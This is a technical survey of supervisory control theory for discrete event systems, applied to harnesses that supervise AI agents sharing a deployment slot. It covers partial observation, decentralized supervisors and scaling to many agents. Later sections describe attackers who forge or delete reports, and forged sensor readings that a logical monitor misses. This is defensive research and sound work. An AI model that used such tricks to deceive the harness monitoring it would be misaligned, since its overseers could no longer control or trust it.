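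Intersections do preserve observability, as Zheng, Shu and Lin (2026) note in *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks*, so every language has a smallest observable language that contains it. A designer can use this language to ensure that certain sequences stay possible, but not to prohibit others, because it can add sequences to the original. In the example, the smallest observable language that contains {ε, *a*, *b*} also contains *ab*.

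### Normality and its price

One way to get a unique answer back is to ask for more than observability. A language K is *normal* if

pr(K) = P⁻¹(P(pr(K))) ∩ L(G).

In words, normality means that any sequence the plant can produce is permitted if its record matches that of a permitted sequence. The record is then enough to tell whether the plant has stayed within K, whereas observability requires only enough information to choose which events to allow next. Every normal language is observable. A union of normal languages is also normal, because its records are the records of its parts combined. A largest controllable and normal sublanguage therefore always exists, and Ramadge and Wonham recommend it as a practical approximation when the legal language fails the test.

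The drawback is that a supervisor restricted to normal languages can never disable an unobservable event, even a controllable one. If s is permitted and the plant can produce an unobservable event u after it, then s and su have the same record, so su must also be permitted. In the message example, {ε, *b*} is not normal because it excludes the unlogged message. The largest normal sublanguage is {ε, *a*}, which never allows the deployment. Normality therefore selects the supervisor that permits the message because the message is unlogged, regardless of the merits of messages and deployments.

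Ramadge and Wonham's example shows how requiring normality can exclude legal behaviour. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track from station A to station B. The track has four sections, and the vehicles must never be in the same section at the same time. Stoplights guard the entrances to sections 1, 2 and 4, but no detector registers a vehicle passing from section 1 to section 2. The legal behaviour has 30 joint states, and the largest controllable normal part of it has 26. Under the resulting supervisor, the second vehicle waits at station A until the first has entered section 4. It may then go as far as section 3, where it waits until the first reaches station B. The supervisor never uses the light at section 2 because it cannot observe vehicles entering that section. A supervisor that used this light could let the second vehicle into section 1 as soon as the first reached section 3,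 and hold it there.

If the supervisor sees every event that it can prevent, observability and normality coincide for controllable languages, so requiring normality adds no restriction. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) uses this fact. To prove it, suppose that a language K is controllable and observable, but that some plant sequence outside pr(K) has the same record as a permitted one. Let σ be the event that first takes this sequence outside pr(K). Since K is controllable, σ must be a controllable event, and therefore an observable one, so it also appears at the corresponding point in the permitted sequence. The two sequences leading up to σ then look alike to the supervisor, but σ is legal after one and illegal after the other, which contradicts the observability of K.

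An execution harness is often in this favourable position because it can log every tool call it admits or refuses. In the deployment slot example, the harness observes both calls even when the *done* events are missing, so the unique best rule is that the first caller keeps the slot. The message example is different because the harness can block the message but cannot observe it. This could happen if the harness can revoke an agent's access to a chat service but doesn't receive a copy of what the agent writes there.

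For cases like that, *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduces a property between the two. This property compares all look-alike sequences in a fixed larger language, such as the legal language, not only those the supervisor still permits. Unions preserve the property, and it lets the supervisor disable unobservable events. It does not help the deployment in the message example, because the sequence *a* belongs to the legal language and still counts against *b* even if the supervisor blocks every message.

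### Tracking the possible states

With full observation, the supervisor always knows the plant's state. When the record is incomplete, it can instead keep a *state estimate*, the set of all states the plant might be in given the record so far. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the update in two steps. When an observable event arrives, the supervisor drops the states in which that event was impossible and moves the rest along the event. It then adds every state the plant could reach from those states by unobservable events that the supervisor currently allows.

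For the deployment slot with unlogged *done* events, the estimates are as follows if agent 1 calls first:

| Record so far | State estimate (agent 1, agent 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | (Idle, Idle) | Allow both calls |
| *call1* | (Queued, Idle) | Refuse *call2* |
| *call1, run1* | (Running, Idle) or (Idle, Idle) | Allow *call1*, refuse *call2* |
| *call1, run1, call1* | (Queued, Idle) | Refuse *call2* |

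Allowing *call1* in the third row is harmless, because agent 1 cannot make the call while its job is running.

The second step of the update makes the supervisor's information depend on its own decisions. In the message example, if the supervisor blocks the message, its estimate contains only the initial state, and it can safely allow the deployment. If it allows the message, its estimate contains two states, and allowing the deployment becomes unsafe. A program that searches for a good supervisor therefore has to consider whole sets of allowed events and how each set would affect later estimates, rather than judge each event separately.

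One method treats the problem as a game played on estimates of the plant's state. The supervisor chooses a set of allowed events, and the plant then produces an observable event that leads to a new estimate. The method deletes the positions in which every choice risks a violation, then those from which the supervisor can no longer avoid a deleted position, much as the standard algorithm deletes states. The survey *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) credits Yin and Lafortune with solving the problem for supervisors that are both maximally permissive and nonblocking.

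Engineers can also use synthesis to improve what the record reveals. In *active diagnosis*, the supervisor restricts the plant so that every unobservable fault shows up in the record after finitely many further events. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a largest normal sublanguage with this property exists and gives an algorithm for computing it. Cui and colleagues address requirements about prediction, such as the supervisor being able to foresee a fault. These are hard to enforce because a forecast depends on decisions the supervisor has not yet made. Their algorithm first assumes a set of future states, then restricts later decisions to be consistent with it.

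### How hard the computation is

The number of possible estimates grows exponentially with the number of states. A plant with |Q| states has 2^|Q| − 1 nonempty sets of states, which is 511 for the nine joint states of the deployment example and more than a billion for the 30 legal states of the guideway. Many of these sets never occur. The supervisor in the deployment example reaches only five, but there is no general guarantee that the number reached will be small.

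Checking whether a given language is observable takes polynomial time. The method in a lecture handout by Schmidt follows two look-alike sequences in parallel and searches for an event that is legal after one and illegal after the other. Its running time grows with |Y|²|X|, where |Y| and |X| are the numbers of states in the specification and the plant. The turn-taking language has five states and the plant has nine, so |Y|²|X| is 225.

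Finding a supervisor is much harder. In *On the control of discrete-event dynamical systems*, Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that dynamic programming easily solves the problem under full observation, but that the problem is intractable in general when observation is imperfect. According to Rudie and Willems's (1993) more detailed summary of his results, whether a solution exists can be decided in polynomial time for a special type of problem but not for the general class, and no polynomial-time algorithm produces the supervisors themselves. Hu and colleagues note that active diagnosis is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so they expect no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

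Computing the supervisor on a simplified model of the plant can reduce the work. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) gives a condition under which the largest normal sublanguage is the same on the simplified model as on the full one. Checking that condition is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The paper therefore also discusses two stronger conditions that are easy to check, and it illustrates the conditions on a railroad controller and part of an MRI scanner.

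A harness can avoid the exponential table by updating its estimate as events arrive. It stores one set of at most |Q| states, and each update examines at most |Q||Σ| transitions. Under the cautious rule, it refuses every event that could lead outside the legal language from at least one state in the estimate. If the legal language is controllable, this is always safe. But the harness may refuse more than it needs to when the estimate includes states that its own earlier refusals have ruled out. It also can't prevent blocking by checking only one event ahead. The plant can reach a state where every way to finish its task requires an event that would be dangerous in some other state of the estimate.

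### When reports can be false

So far we have assumed that each event is either recorded correctly or not recorded at all. An attacker who controls a sensor or a network connection can also delete reports, insert forged ones or replace one with another. An execution harness has the same problem if a compromised tool reports on its own results, or if agents can write to the log that the harness reads.

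Feng Lin has studied this problem with several groups of co-authors. In their model, each vulnerable step of the plant has an *attack language*, the set of reports that might reach the supervisor in place of the true one. If the set contains the empty string ε, the attacker can delete the report. If it contains the true event followed by another, the attacker can insert an event. Engineers who know nothing about the attacker can let the set contain every possible sequence of observable events. A single event sequence can therefore produce any of several records, and the supervisor sees only one of them. The attacker may also reverse the supervisor's decisions about certain controllable events.

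Since nobody can predict what the attacker will do, the closed loop no longer has a single language. Lin's groups work with two bounds. The *large language* contains every sequence that could occur under some attack, and the *small language* contains the sequences that remain possible under every attack. A safety rule has to hold for the large language, and any tasks the plant must always be able to perform have to lie in the small language.

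For the upper bound, Zheng and colleagues build on an earlier theorem, which states that a supervisor whose large language is exactly K exists if and only if K meets two conditions. The first is ordinary controllability, except that events also count as uncontrollable if the attacker can reverse the supervisor's refusal of them. The second, which replaces observability, requires that whenever σ is legal after s, at least one possible record of s makes σ safe to allow. This means that σ would not lead outside the legal language after any permitted sequence that could have left the same record.

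This weaker form of observability is not preserved under unions or intersections. Checking it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, because the algorithm must track the plant's true state together with all the estimates that the supervisor might hold. Even for five states, 2 to the power 2⁵ is more than four billion. When a legal language fails the test, Zheng and colleagues can compute a smaller language that passes, but finding a maximal one is still an open problem.

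Wang, Shu and Lin (2025) prove a matching theorem for the lower bound in *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Small Language Under Cyber Attacks*. The guaranteed behaviour excludes every event that the attacker can disable, since no supervisor can guarantee that such an event will be available. The theorem's second condition arises because a supervisor that guarantees an event after some sequences may also have to guarantee it after other sequences with the same possible records.

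A designer may want the two bounds to coincide, so that attacks make no difference to what the plant can do. Lin and colleagues show that this requires a stronger condition, the most natural extension of observability. If σ is legal after s and illegal after s′, then s and s′ must have no possible record in common. Meeting the conditions for the upper and lower bounds separately is not enough, because each bound might need a different supervisor. Keeping the closed loop nonblocking under every attack also requires the stronger condition.

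The deployment slot shows how much depends on the kind of attack. The table compares what the best collision-free supervisor can allow in each case with what stays possible under every attack:

| Reports of *done* events | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | The agents take turns | The agents take turns |
| Never logged | The first caller keeps the slot | The first caller keeps the slot |
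| The attacker may delete them | The agents take turns | The first caller keeps the slot |
| The attacker may forge any number | The first caller keeps the slot | The first caller keeps the slot |

If the attacker can only delete reports, the supervisor can safely release the slot when it sees a *done* event, because every report it sees is genuine. The attacker can still keep the second agent waiting forever by deleting every *done* report. If the attacker can forge reports, a *done* event in the record is no evidence that a job has ended, so the supervisor's best option is to ignore it.

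When a specification fails the conditions, Lin and colleagues say engineers can either learn more about the attacker, which shrinks the attack languages, or restrict the plant further. For the slot, the first option might mean having the service sign its reports so that nobody can forge them. The second means giving the slot permanently to the first caller.

Another line of work tries to detect the attack. A logical monitor raises an alarm only when the record contains something the supervised plant could not have produced, so it misses forgeries that look normal. Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025), in *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*, give the example of a self-driving car that follows a car with a human driver. The supervisor keeps the self-driving car from closing the gap when the distance is 1. An attacker inserts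 a false reading of 2, the supervisor lets the car move closer, and the cars collide. The logical monitor raises no alarm because 2 is an ordinary reading.

Fahim and colleagues therefore add probabilities to the plant model. Under supervision, the distance actually grows from 1 to 2 with a probability of only about 0.11, so an attacker who reports this change whenever it helps the attack leaves an unlikely record. In the example, their method detects every attack strategy in the class they study at a confidence level of 0.9, including one that waits for the second opportunity before forging a reading. They can check in polynomial time whether a system allows such detection. The method needs reliable probabilities for the plant's events, which the basic theory does not require.

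## Dividing supervision among several supervisors

Each supervisor so far has been a single program with a model of the whole plant, and such models grow quickly as machines or agents are added. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a workcell with ten machines of five states each, which has about 10 million joint states. A single supervisor also needs every relevant event to reach one place, which is awkward when agents run on separate systems. Engineers can divide the work by rule, so that each supervisor enforces one requirement, or by place, so that each supervisor observes and controls one part of the plant.

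### One supervisor for each rule

In *modular* supervision, each supervisor observes the whole plant but enforces only one rule, and an event can happen only if all the supervisors allow it. Ramadge and Wonham proposed this arrangement in 1987. Each supervisor can be small, but supervisors that work correctly on their own can block each other.

Suppose a release needs two resources, the deployment slot X and a test database Y. Agent 1 takes X and then Y, while agent 2 takes Y and then X. Each agent keeps any resource it has taken until its release ends, then gives up both. The harness can refuse any request for a resource. An X module ensures that only one agent holds X at a time, and a Y module does the same for Y.

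Each module is nonblocking on its own. The X module doesn't limit Y, so when it runs alone, an agent that holds X can always take Y and finish. But when both modules run, agent 1 may take X while agent 2 takes Y. The Y module then prevents agent 1 from taking Y, and the X module prevents agent 2 from taking X. Neither agent releases what it holds, so both wait forever, even though both rules are satisfied.

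The condition that rules this out is *nonconflict*. Let K₁ and K₂ be the marked languages that the two modules enforce. They are nonconflicting if

pr(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pr(K₁) ∩ pr(K₂)

The right-hand side contains the sequences that can still end in a completed task under each module separately, while the left-hand side contains only those that can still end in one allowed by both. In the example, "agent 1 takes X, agent 2 takes Y" belongs only to the right-hand side. The X module would let agent 1 finish first and the Y module would let agent 2 finish first, but no single continuation satisfies both.

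If the modules are nonconflicting, dividing the work does not make supervision more restrictive. If s is a sequence in pr(K₁ ∩ K₂) and the plant can produce an uncontrollable event u after it, then su is in both pr(K₁) and pr(K₂), because K₁ and K₂ are controllable. Since the modules are nonconflicting, su is also in pr(K₁ ∩ K₂). The joint behaviour is therefore controllable, and the closed loop never blocks. If each module also enforces the largest controllable sublanguage for its own rule, the modules together allow everything that any single supervisor for both rules allows, because that supervisor must satisfy each rule.

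Engineers cannot establish nonconflict by testing the modules one at a time. They have to solve the nonblocking problem for the whole plant, which again takes exponential effort, as Wonham and his co-authors explain. *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2005) shows that many such problems are PSPACE-complete, even for plain finite automata that run in parallel.

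When modules conflict, engineers can add a *coordinator*, another supervisor whose only task is to remove the conflict. In the example, the two modules allow six of the nine joint states, and the coordinator excludes the one in which each agent holds one resource. It prevents agent 2 from taking Y while agent 1 holds X, and agent 1 from taking X while agent 2 holds Y. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (2013) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two local supervisors and a coordinator to achieve a specification together.

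Engineers keep the coordinator small by computing it from a simplified plant model that leaves out some events. *Optimal Non-blocking Decentralized Supervisory Control Using G-Control Consistency* (2017) gives a condition on the simplification that ensures the divided supervisors allow exactly the behavior a central supervisor would, and applies it to a gas compressor station. Wonham and his co-authors report that layers of local supervisors and coordinators handled a benchmark production cell with 10⁸ states.

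### Supervisors that see only part of the plant

The modules above share a complete record of events. In *decentralized* supervision, each supervisor can observe only some events and refuse only some. Karen Rudie and Wonham set out the theory in *Think globally, act locally* (1992). Supervisor i keeps a record Pᵢ(s), which is the sequence s with the events it cannot observe erased. An event goes ahead unless a supervisor that can refuse it does.

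A language K is *coobservable* if there is always somebody who can tell that an illegal event is illegal. More exactly, take any s in pr(K) and any controllable event σ that the plant can produce after s but that leads outside pr(K). At least one supervisor i must then meet two requirements:

- It can refuse σ.
- No sequence s′ in pr(K) with Pᵢ(s′) = Pᵢ(s) has s′σ in pr(K).

With one supervisor, coobservability is ordinary observability. The single-supervisor theorem keeps its form with several supervisors. For a nonempty K, supervisors exist that make the closed loop generate exactly pr(K) if and only if K is controllable and coobservable. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) gives the control law that achieves this. Each supervisor applies the optimistic rule to its own record, allowing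 any event that is legal after some permitted sequence that would produce that record. No supervisor then refuses a legal event, and coobservability guarantees that at least one supervisor refuses each illegal event. The converse follows as it does for one supervisor.

The deployment slot fails this test if each agent has its own harness. Each supervisor then observes only its own agent's events and can refuse only that agent's call. In the five-state solution, *call2* is legal at the start and illegal after *call1*. Only supervisor 2 can refuse it, but supervisor 2 has observed no events in either case, so it cannot determine whether the slot is free. The two supervisors therefore cannot let the agents take turns.

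The two supervisors cannot give the slot to whichever agent calls first. If supervisor 1 allows *call1* at the start, supervisor 2 must refuse *call2* from the start, because agent 1 may already have called without supervisor 2 knowing. Someone must therefore assign the slot permanently to one agent before the system runs.

The two allocations also show that the union of two coobservable languages need not be coobservable, so a best solution need not exist. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) proposes a stronger property that unions do preserve, and an algorithm for finding the largest sublanguage that has it. For the slot, this unique solution is useless because it refuses both calls forever. The problem is symmetric between the agents, so a unique largest solution must be too, and refusing both calls is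 the only safe symmetric solution.

### Two ways to combine decisions

When several supervisors can disable the same event, the designer has to choose how to combine their decisions. Under Rudie and Wonham's rule, "disable if any objects", a supervisor that cannot tell whether an event is legal allows it and relies on the others to object. Under the alternative, "enable if any approves", an unsure supervisor withholds its approval. This second rule requires a different form of coobservability. Whenever a controllable event is legal, at least one supervisor must be able to tell that it is. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) combined the two rules in a general architecture that lets the designer choose one for each event.

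Each rule handles some cases that the other cannot. Suppose a release is legal only after both a test and a security scan, and one supervisor observes only the test while another observes only the scan. Under "disable if any objects", each supervisor objects until its own check has occurred, so the release stays disabled until both have. Under "enable if any approves", neither supervisor could ever approve, because neither can tell whether the other check has occurred.

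Suppose a release needs approval from only one of two managers, and each supervisor observes a different manager. The rule "enable if any approves" works, but "disable if any objects" fails. Before either manager has approved, neither supervisor can rule out that the other manager has, so neither objects and the release goes ahead without approval.

"Disable if any objects" allows an action whenever no supervisor objects, so it may be less cautious than it sounds. If the supervisor that watches the security scan crashes and sends no objection, the release can go ahead without a scan. Under "enable if any approves", a crashed supervisor cannot let anything through, but a single mistaken approval is enough to allow an action.

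Later work let supervisors send conditional decisions, such as "enable if nobody disables", or their whole estimate of the plant's state. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, considered a rule that control engineers had ignored because it makes little intuitive sense. Each of two supervisors sends a single bit, and the event goes ahead when the bits differ (an exclusive-or). Yin proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether two supervisors can achieve a given language under this rule. He attributes the difference from the two usual rules to monotonicity. Under those rules, an extra vote to enable can never cause the event to be disabled, but under exclusive-or it can.

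### What an algorithm can decide

Small changes in the question alter the answer, even under the ordinary rule, which disables an event if any supervisor objects. In each case below, finite automata describe the plant and the specification, and the designer has fixed which events each supervisor can observe and disable.

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is a given language coobservable? | Yes |
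| Do supervisors exist that keep the plant within the specification? | Yes |
| Do supervisors exist that keep the plant within the specification and never block? | No |

For two supervisors, the coobservability test in Schmidt's lecture notes tracks the plant, the actual sequence and one look-alike sequence for each supervisor. Its running time grows with |Y|³|X|, where |Y| and |X| are the numbers of states in the specification and the plant. For the turn-taking language, this product is 5³ × 9 = 1,125. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of supervisors, but Yin notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard in that number.

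The second question is easy to answer in its plain form, because disabling every controllable event is the most restrictive supervision possible. If the plant can still violate the specification under that supervision, no set of supervisors can prevent it.

That shortcut fails for the third question, since refusing everything may leave a task unfinished. Komenda and Masopust credit Tripakis and Thistle with proving that no algorithm can answer this question for every plant. So nobody can write a general synthesis program for nonblocking decentralized supervision that always finds a solution when one exists and always reports when there is none. Particular cases can still be simple, such as the deployment slot, where the answer is yes because refusing every call leaves the plant in its marked state.

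Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, reached his result by studying observers that do not control anything. Each observer records the events it can see, and afterwards a central point compares the complete records and decides whether the sequence was legal. This is possible unless some legal sequence and some illegal sequence look identical to each observer. Tripakis proved that an algorithm can check whether such a pair exists for one observer but not for two or more. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about arranging pairs of words so that the first words, read in order, spell the same text as the second words.

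A question about pooled records can affect supervisors that never exchange messages directly because, as Tripakis explains in *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005), supervisors in some plants can communicate through the plant itself. One supervisor allows or refuses an event that another observes, and so passes on part of its record. An algorithm for decentralized control would have to account for every code that supervisors could make from these choices, however long the messages.

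Pooling the supervisors' records does not always help. In Tripakis's simplest example, the plant produces either *ab*, which is legal, or *ba*, which is not. One observer sees only *a* and the other sees only *b*, so their combined records are the same in both cases. Similarly, if one service logged approvals and another logged deployments without a common clock, nobody could tell from the logs whether the approval came first.

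Some restrictions make the problem decidable. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) studies observers without a central decision point and requires that, for every sequence, at least one observer can tell whether it is legal. An algorithm can check this condition, and if it holds, finite automata can serve as the observers. Yin points out that designers can also limit each supervisor's memory. A program could then, in principle, try every possible set of supervisors, although there would be a great many.

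Supervisors are harder to design when the rule for combining their decisions is also left open. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) shows that if this rule is unrestricted, it is undecidable whether supervisors exist that achieve a given language exactly.

### Letting supervisors communicate

The obvious remedy for the deployment slot problem is to let the supervisors exchange messages. Supervisor 1 reports *call1* and *done1* to supervisor 2, which reports *call2* and *done2* in return. Neither needs the other agent's *run* event, since the two-state lock doesn't use it. Sharing these four events makes the turn-taking language coobservable.

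Komenda and Masopust turn this idea into a general method. They extend the set of events that each supervisor observes until the specification splits into parts that the supervisors can handle separately. They then compute each supervisor from its own part. The result is coobservable by construction as long as the supervisors do not conflict. Ricker and Rudie (2000), in *Know Means No*, use a logic of knowledge to determine what each supervisor can infer from its record, which helps designers see where a message is needed.

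Finding the smallest sufficient set of messages is much harder. Wonham and his co-authors explain that the supervisors' decisions about what to send and their decisions about control affect each other. They add that observing more events does not necessarily make it easier to tell the relevant states apart.

These methods also assume that messages arrive instantly. *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication* (Tripakis, 2004) measures delay in events. Under a bound of k, the plant can execute at most k events between the sending of a message and its arrival. Even with a bound of one, the lock on the deployment slot can fail, because agent 2 can call after agent 1 has called but before the message reaches supervisor 2, which puts both jobs in the queue.

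A more restrictive scheme prevents collisions however late messages arrive. Supervisor 1 allows agent 1 one release, then refuses further calls until it receives a message that agent 2 has finished one. Supervisor 2 applies the same rule to agent 2, but starts by refusing calls until it receives the first such message about agent 1. The agents must alternate, so if one has nothing to release, the other has to wait.

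According to Tripakis's 2005 survey, the control problem is decidable if delays are bounded and the network neither loses nor reorders messages. The 2018 history by Wonham and his co-authors cites the same 2004 paper but describes the general problem as undecidable for bounded delays too. Tripakis's narrower statement is safer to rely on because it specifies the kind of network. *Distributed supervisory control of discrete-event systems with communication delay* takes a more practical approach and tests whether given controllers are *delay-robust*, meaning logically equivalent to their delay-free versions. The two-state lock would fail this test.

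### Splitting a central supervisor

Engineers can avoid the difficulties of decentralized synthesis by computing a central supervisor first and then dividing it. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures* (Cai and Wonham, 2013) describes a method that gives each agent a local controller for its own events. To build an agent's controller, a program merges states of the central supervisor if they never require different decisions about that agent's events and if any event possible in both leads to states that are also merged.

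The central supervisor for the deployment slot has five states. Agent 1's controller only decides about *call1* and needs just two. It disables *call1* from the moment agent 2 calls until agent 2's job ends, so it only has to follow *call2* and *done2*. During the merging, the program identifies which events each controller needs, so nobody has to design the communication beforehand.

Cai and Wonham prove that the local controllers together allow exactly what the central supervisor allows, so if the central supervisor is nonblocking and maximally permissive, the divided version is too. Their 2013 paper adapts the method to a compact representation of very large plants and applies it to a semiconductor manufacturing system. The method requires computing the central supervisor first, and the equivalence again depends on messages arriving promptly.

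### Coordination modules

Research on multi-agent systems usually has no outside supervisor. The agents coordinate among themselves by sending messages about what they have done. Seow, Pham and colleagues, in *Coordination Planning*, showed that this problem is mathematically equivalent to supervision. Let A₁ and A₂ be the automata of two agents and S a supervisor for both. Their theorem states that

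S ⊓ (A₁ ∥ A₂) ≡ (A₁ ∥ S′₁) ∥ (S′₂ ∥ A₂)

Here ∥ is the synchronous product, ⊓ is the same operation for automata with identical event sets, and ≡ means that both sides have the same generated and marked languages. S′₁, agent 1's *coordination module*, is a copy of S without the agent 2 events that never change S's state, and S′₂ is the corresponding copy for agent 2. The left side describes a supervisor controlling both agents from outside, while on the right side each agent carries its own module. In the two-state lock, the *run* events never change the state, so agent 1's module omits *run2* and agent 2's module omits *run1*. The agents still have to notify each other of calls and completed jobs.

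Since each module is almost a full copy of the supervisor, some agents receive more messages than they need. In *Discrete-Event Coordination Design for Distributed Agents*, Pham and Seow therefore compute each module separately. They call a language *coordinable* if it is controllable and every agent can observe enough from its own events and the communicated ones. They prove that coordination modules exist exactly when the language is coordinable. Their algorithm looks for a small set of messages and small modules, though it does not guarantee the smallest.

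In Pham and Seow's framework, an agent's designer can also protect an important event from the other agents' needs by declaring it uncontrollable.

The equivalence assumes that every agent follows its module. A language model might not follow a module that is only part of its instructions, so the module would have to run in each agent's execution harness.

### Supervising at two levels of detail

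Supervision can also be divided by level, with a high-level supervisor deciding on large steps and a lower level handling the details. The large steps must match what the lower level can control. Wonham and his co-authors describe a high-level supervisor whose decisions are more restrictive in practice than its model predicts, because the model omits relevant details. Adding those details fixes the mismatch but may make the high-level model larger than the original plant.

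*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) shows when this division is exact for an agent whose behaviour is given by a program. It uses ConGolog, an agent programming language based on a logic of actions, which can describe infinitely many states. A low-level program implements each high-level action.

In one example, an agent must deliver a priority shipment from a warehouse to a café without delay. At the high level, the agent chooses among routes. Route C leads to a place where an uncontrollable delay may occur, so the high-level supervisor forbids it and allows only route A followed by route B. At the low level, the agent chooses individual roads, and the delay may come from bad weather or road maintenance. Because route C is already forbidden, the low-level supervisor never has to examine its roads. It allows either of two roads for route B, one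 of which is open only at night. The agent then unloads the shipment and gets a signature.

Banihashemi and her co-authors prove that the low-level supervisor obtained this way allows exactly the same complete runs as the maximally permissive one computed directly from the detailed model. The supervisor obtained this way is usually much easier to compute, because the search only has to extend to the end of the current high-level action.

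The proof relies on an assumption called *local controllability*, which requires that any set of next actions a supervisor can enforce at one level also be enforceable at the other. This can fail when two controllable high-level actions, α and β, start with the same low-level action. Suppose the low-level program for α performs *a* and then the uncontrollable *u₁*, and the program for β performs *a* and then the uncontrollable *u₂*. A high-level supervisor could allow α and forbid β. At the low level, nothing can prevent *u₂* once *a* has happened, so the supervisor must allow both α and β or neither.

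The theorem covers a single agent that must finish each high-level action before starting the next. This assumption suits a courier, but it would hide the problem with the deployment slot. If a high-level model treated each agent's *call*, *run* and *done* as one uninterrupted action called "deploy", two deployments could never overlap in the model, so the high-level supervisor would have nothing to prevent.

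The upper level can be an agent. Hubbard (2000), in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control Systems*, showed that the automaton usually used to model a supervisor can also model an agent that supervises another agent. The model applies to a supervising AI agent only if the agent's decisions follow the automaton, and instructions to a language model cannot guarantee that they will.

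## Supervising many agents without listing every joint state

The standard algorithm works on joint states, and each agent added to the deployment service triples their number. There are 3ⁿ joint states for n agents, or 59,049 for ten agents and about 3.5 billion for twenty. For twenty agents, the algorithm's worst-case bound, |Q|²|Σ|, is about 7 × 10²⁰ steps. Almost all of this work goes into states that the supervisor never lets the plant reach. Under the one-slot rule, at most one agent can be Queued or Running while the rest are Idle, which leaves 2n + 1 joint states, or 41 for twenty agents.

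### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, found that a polynomial-time synthesis algorithm is very unlikely to exist when the plant consists of several concurrent components or when the legal language is the intersection of several specifications. They concluded that synthesis cannot, in general, avoid a state space that grows exponentially with the total number of components and specifications.

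Rohloff and Lafortune proved that deciding whether a supervisor exists for a plant given as components is PSPACE-complete. A program can therefore answer the question with polynomial memory, by exploring joint states without storing them all, but it may need exponential time. Checking a finished design is hard too. In *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, Masopust (2017) studied whether components that are each nonblocking remain nonblocking when they run together. No polynomial-time algorithm for this is known, and experts believe none exists.

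These results are about arbitrary collections of components. Twenty copies of one agent competing for one slot form a much more regular system, and most practical methods rely on some such regularity.

### One template for identical agents

Liu, Cai and Li (2017), in *On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems*, sort the agents into groups whose members differ only in the names of their events. A *relabelling* R gives corresponding events the same name, so that *call1*, *call2* and the rest all become *call*. It must never merge a controllable event with an uncontrollable one. After relabelling, all the agents in a group have the same automaton, which is the group's *template*. The supervisor is then computed in four steps:

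1. For each group, choose a number k of agents that may work at the same time. Combine k agents, relabel the result, and combine the relabelled groups into one small plant.
2. Relabel the specification.
3. Compute a supervisor for the small plant with the standard algorithm.
4. In this supervisor, replace each template event with all the individual events it stands for.

The first three steps do not depend on the total number of agents, and the fourth adds events but no states. Earlier methods that exploited symmetry between agents could handle shared events, but their models still grew with the number of agents.

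In one of the paper's examples, agents compete for a single resource. If they all formed one group, relabelling would erase the difference between agents that the rule depends on, so Liu, Cai and Li split them arbitrarily into two groups. The same method works for the deployment slot. With k = 1 in both groups, the small plant is the earlier one with nine joint states, and its supervisor has the same five states, except that "agent 1 calls" now means "some agent in group 1 calls". This supervisor works whether there are two agents or two thousand. It is also maximally permissive, because with a single slot, only one agent can work at a time.

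The method requires each agent to be nonblocking on its own and agents to share no events. The specification must treat all members of a group alike, and a supervisor must exist for the case of one agent per group. The main condition is that when the small plant and the full plant have followed the same relabelled sequence, any uncontrollable event that can come next in the full plant must also be possible in the small one. Otherwise, the supervisor would not account for it.

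Checking this directly would require building the full plant, but Liu, Cai and Li prove that it is enough to compare each template with two agents from its group. The deployment agents pass because a job can start or end only after a call, and calls are controllable. An agent whose work begins with an incoming customer request would fail, because the template must deal with one request before it can receive another, whereas a second agent could receive a request immediately. Liu, Cai and Li have a variant for agents that start with an uncontrollable event, but it requires computing the full plant.

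A small k makes the supervisor less permissive. If the deployment service had five slots, two groups with k = 1 would never use more than two of them. In one of the paper's examples, a group of input machines fills a buffer with b places and a group of output machines empties it. If each group has at least b machines, the template supervisor allows everything that is safe only once k reaches b in both groups. There is no general rule yet for finding the smallest sufficient k, and a larger k makes the small plant bigger. The theorem guarantees that the template supervisor never allows anything unsafe and allows at least what a supervisor for one agent per group would.

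Liu, Cai and Li also split the template supervisor into local controllers, using the localization method described earlier. Every agent in a group gets the same controller, which has four states in the single-resource example. A new agent therefore needs only a copy of this controller, although each copy must still receive information about events at other agents.

### Templates with an incomplete record

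*Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems with Partial Observation* (Liu, Komenda and Li, 2021) extends the method to supervisors that do not observe every event. The relabelling must now also keep observable and unobservable events apart, and the third step computes the largest relatively observable sublanguage. Different groups may share events, but agents within a group still may not. The specification must contain all its own prefixes, so this version does not deal with blocking.

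Safety again depends on a check with two agents per group, and the deployment slot shows why. Suppose the service does not log the *done* events. In the two-agent example, the supervisor could infer from a second *call1* that agent 1's earlier job had ended, because an agent can call only from Idle. After relabelling, this inference is no longer valid, because the second *call* may come from another agent in the same group while the first agent's job is still running. A supervisor that allowed it would cause a collision. The two-agent check fails for this reason, so the engineer learns that the template is unsafe before using it.

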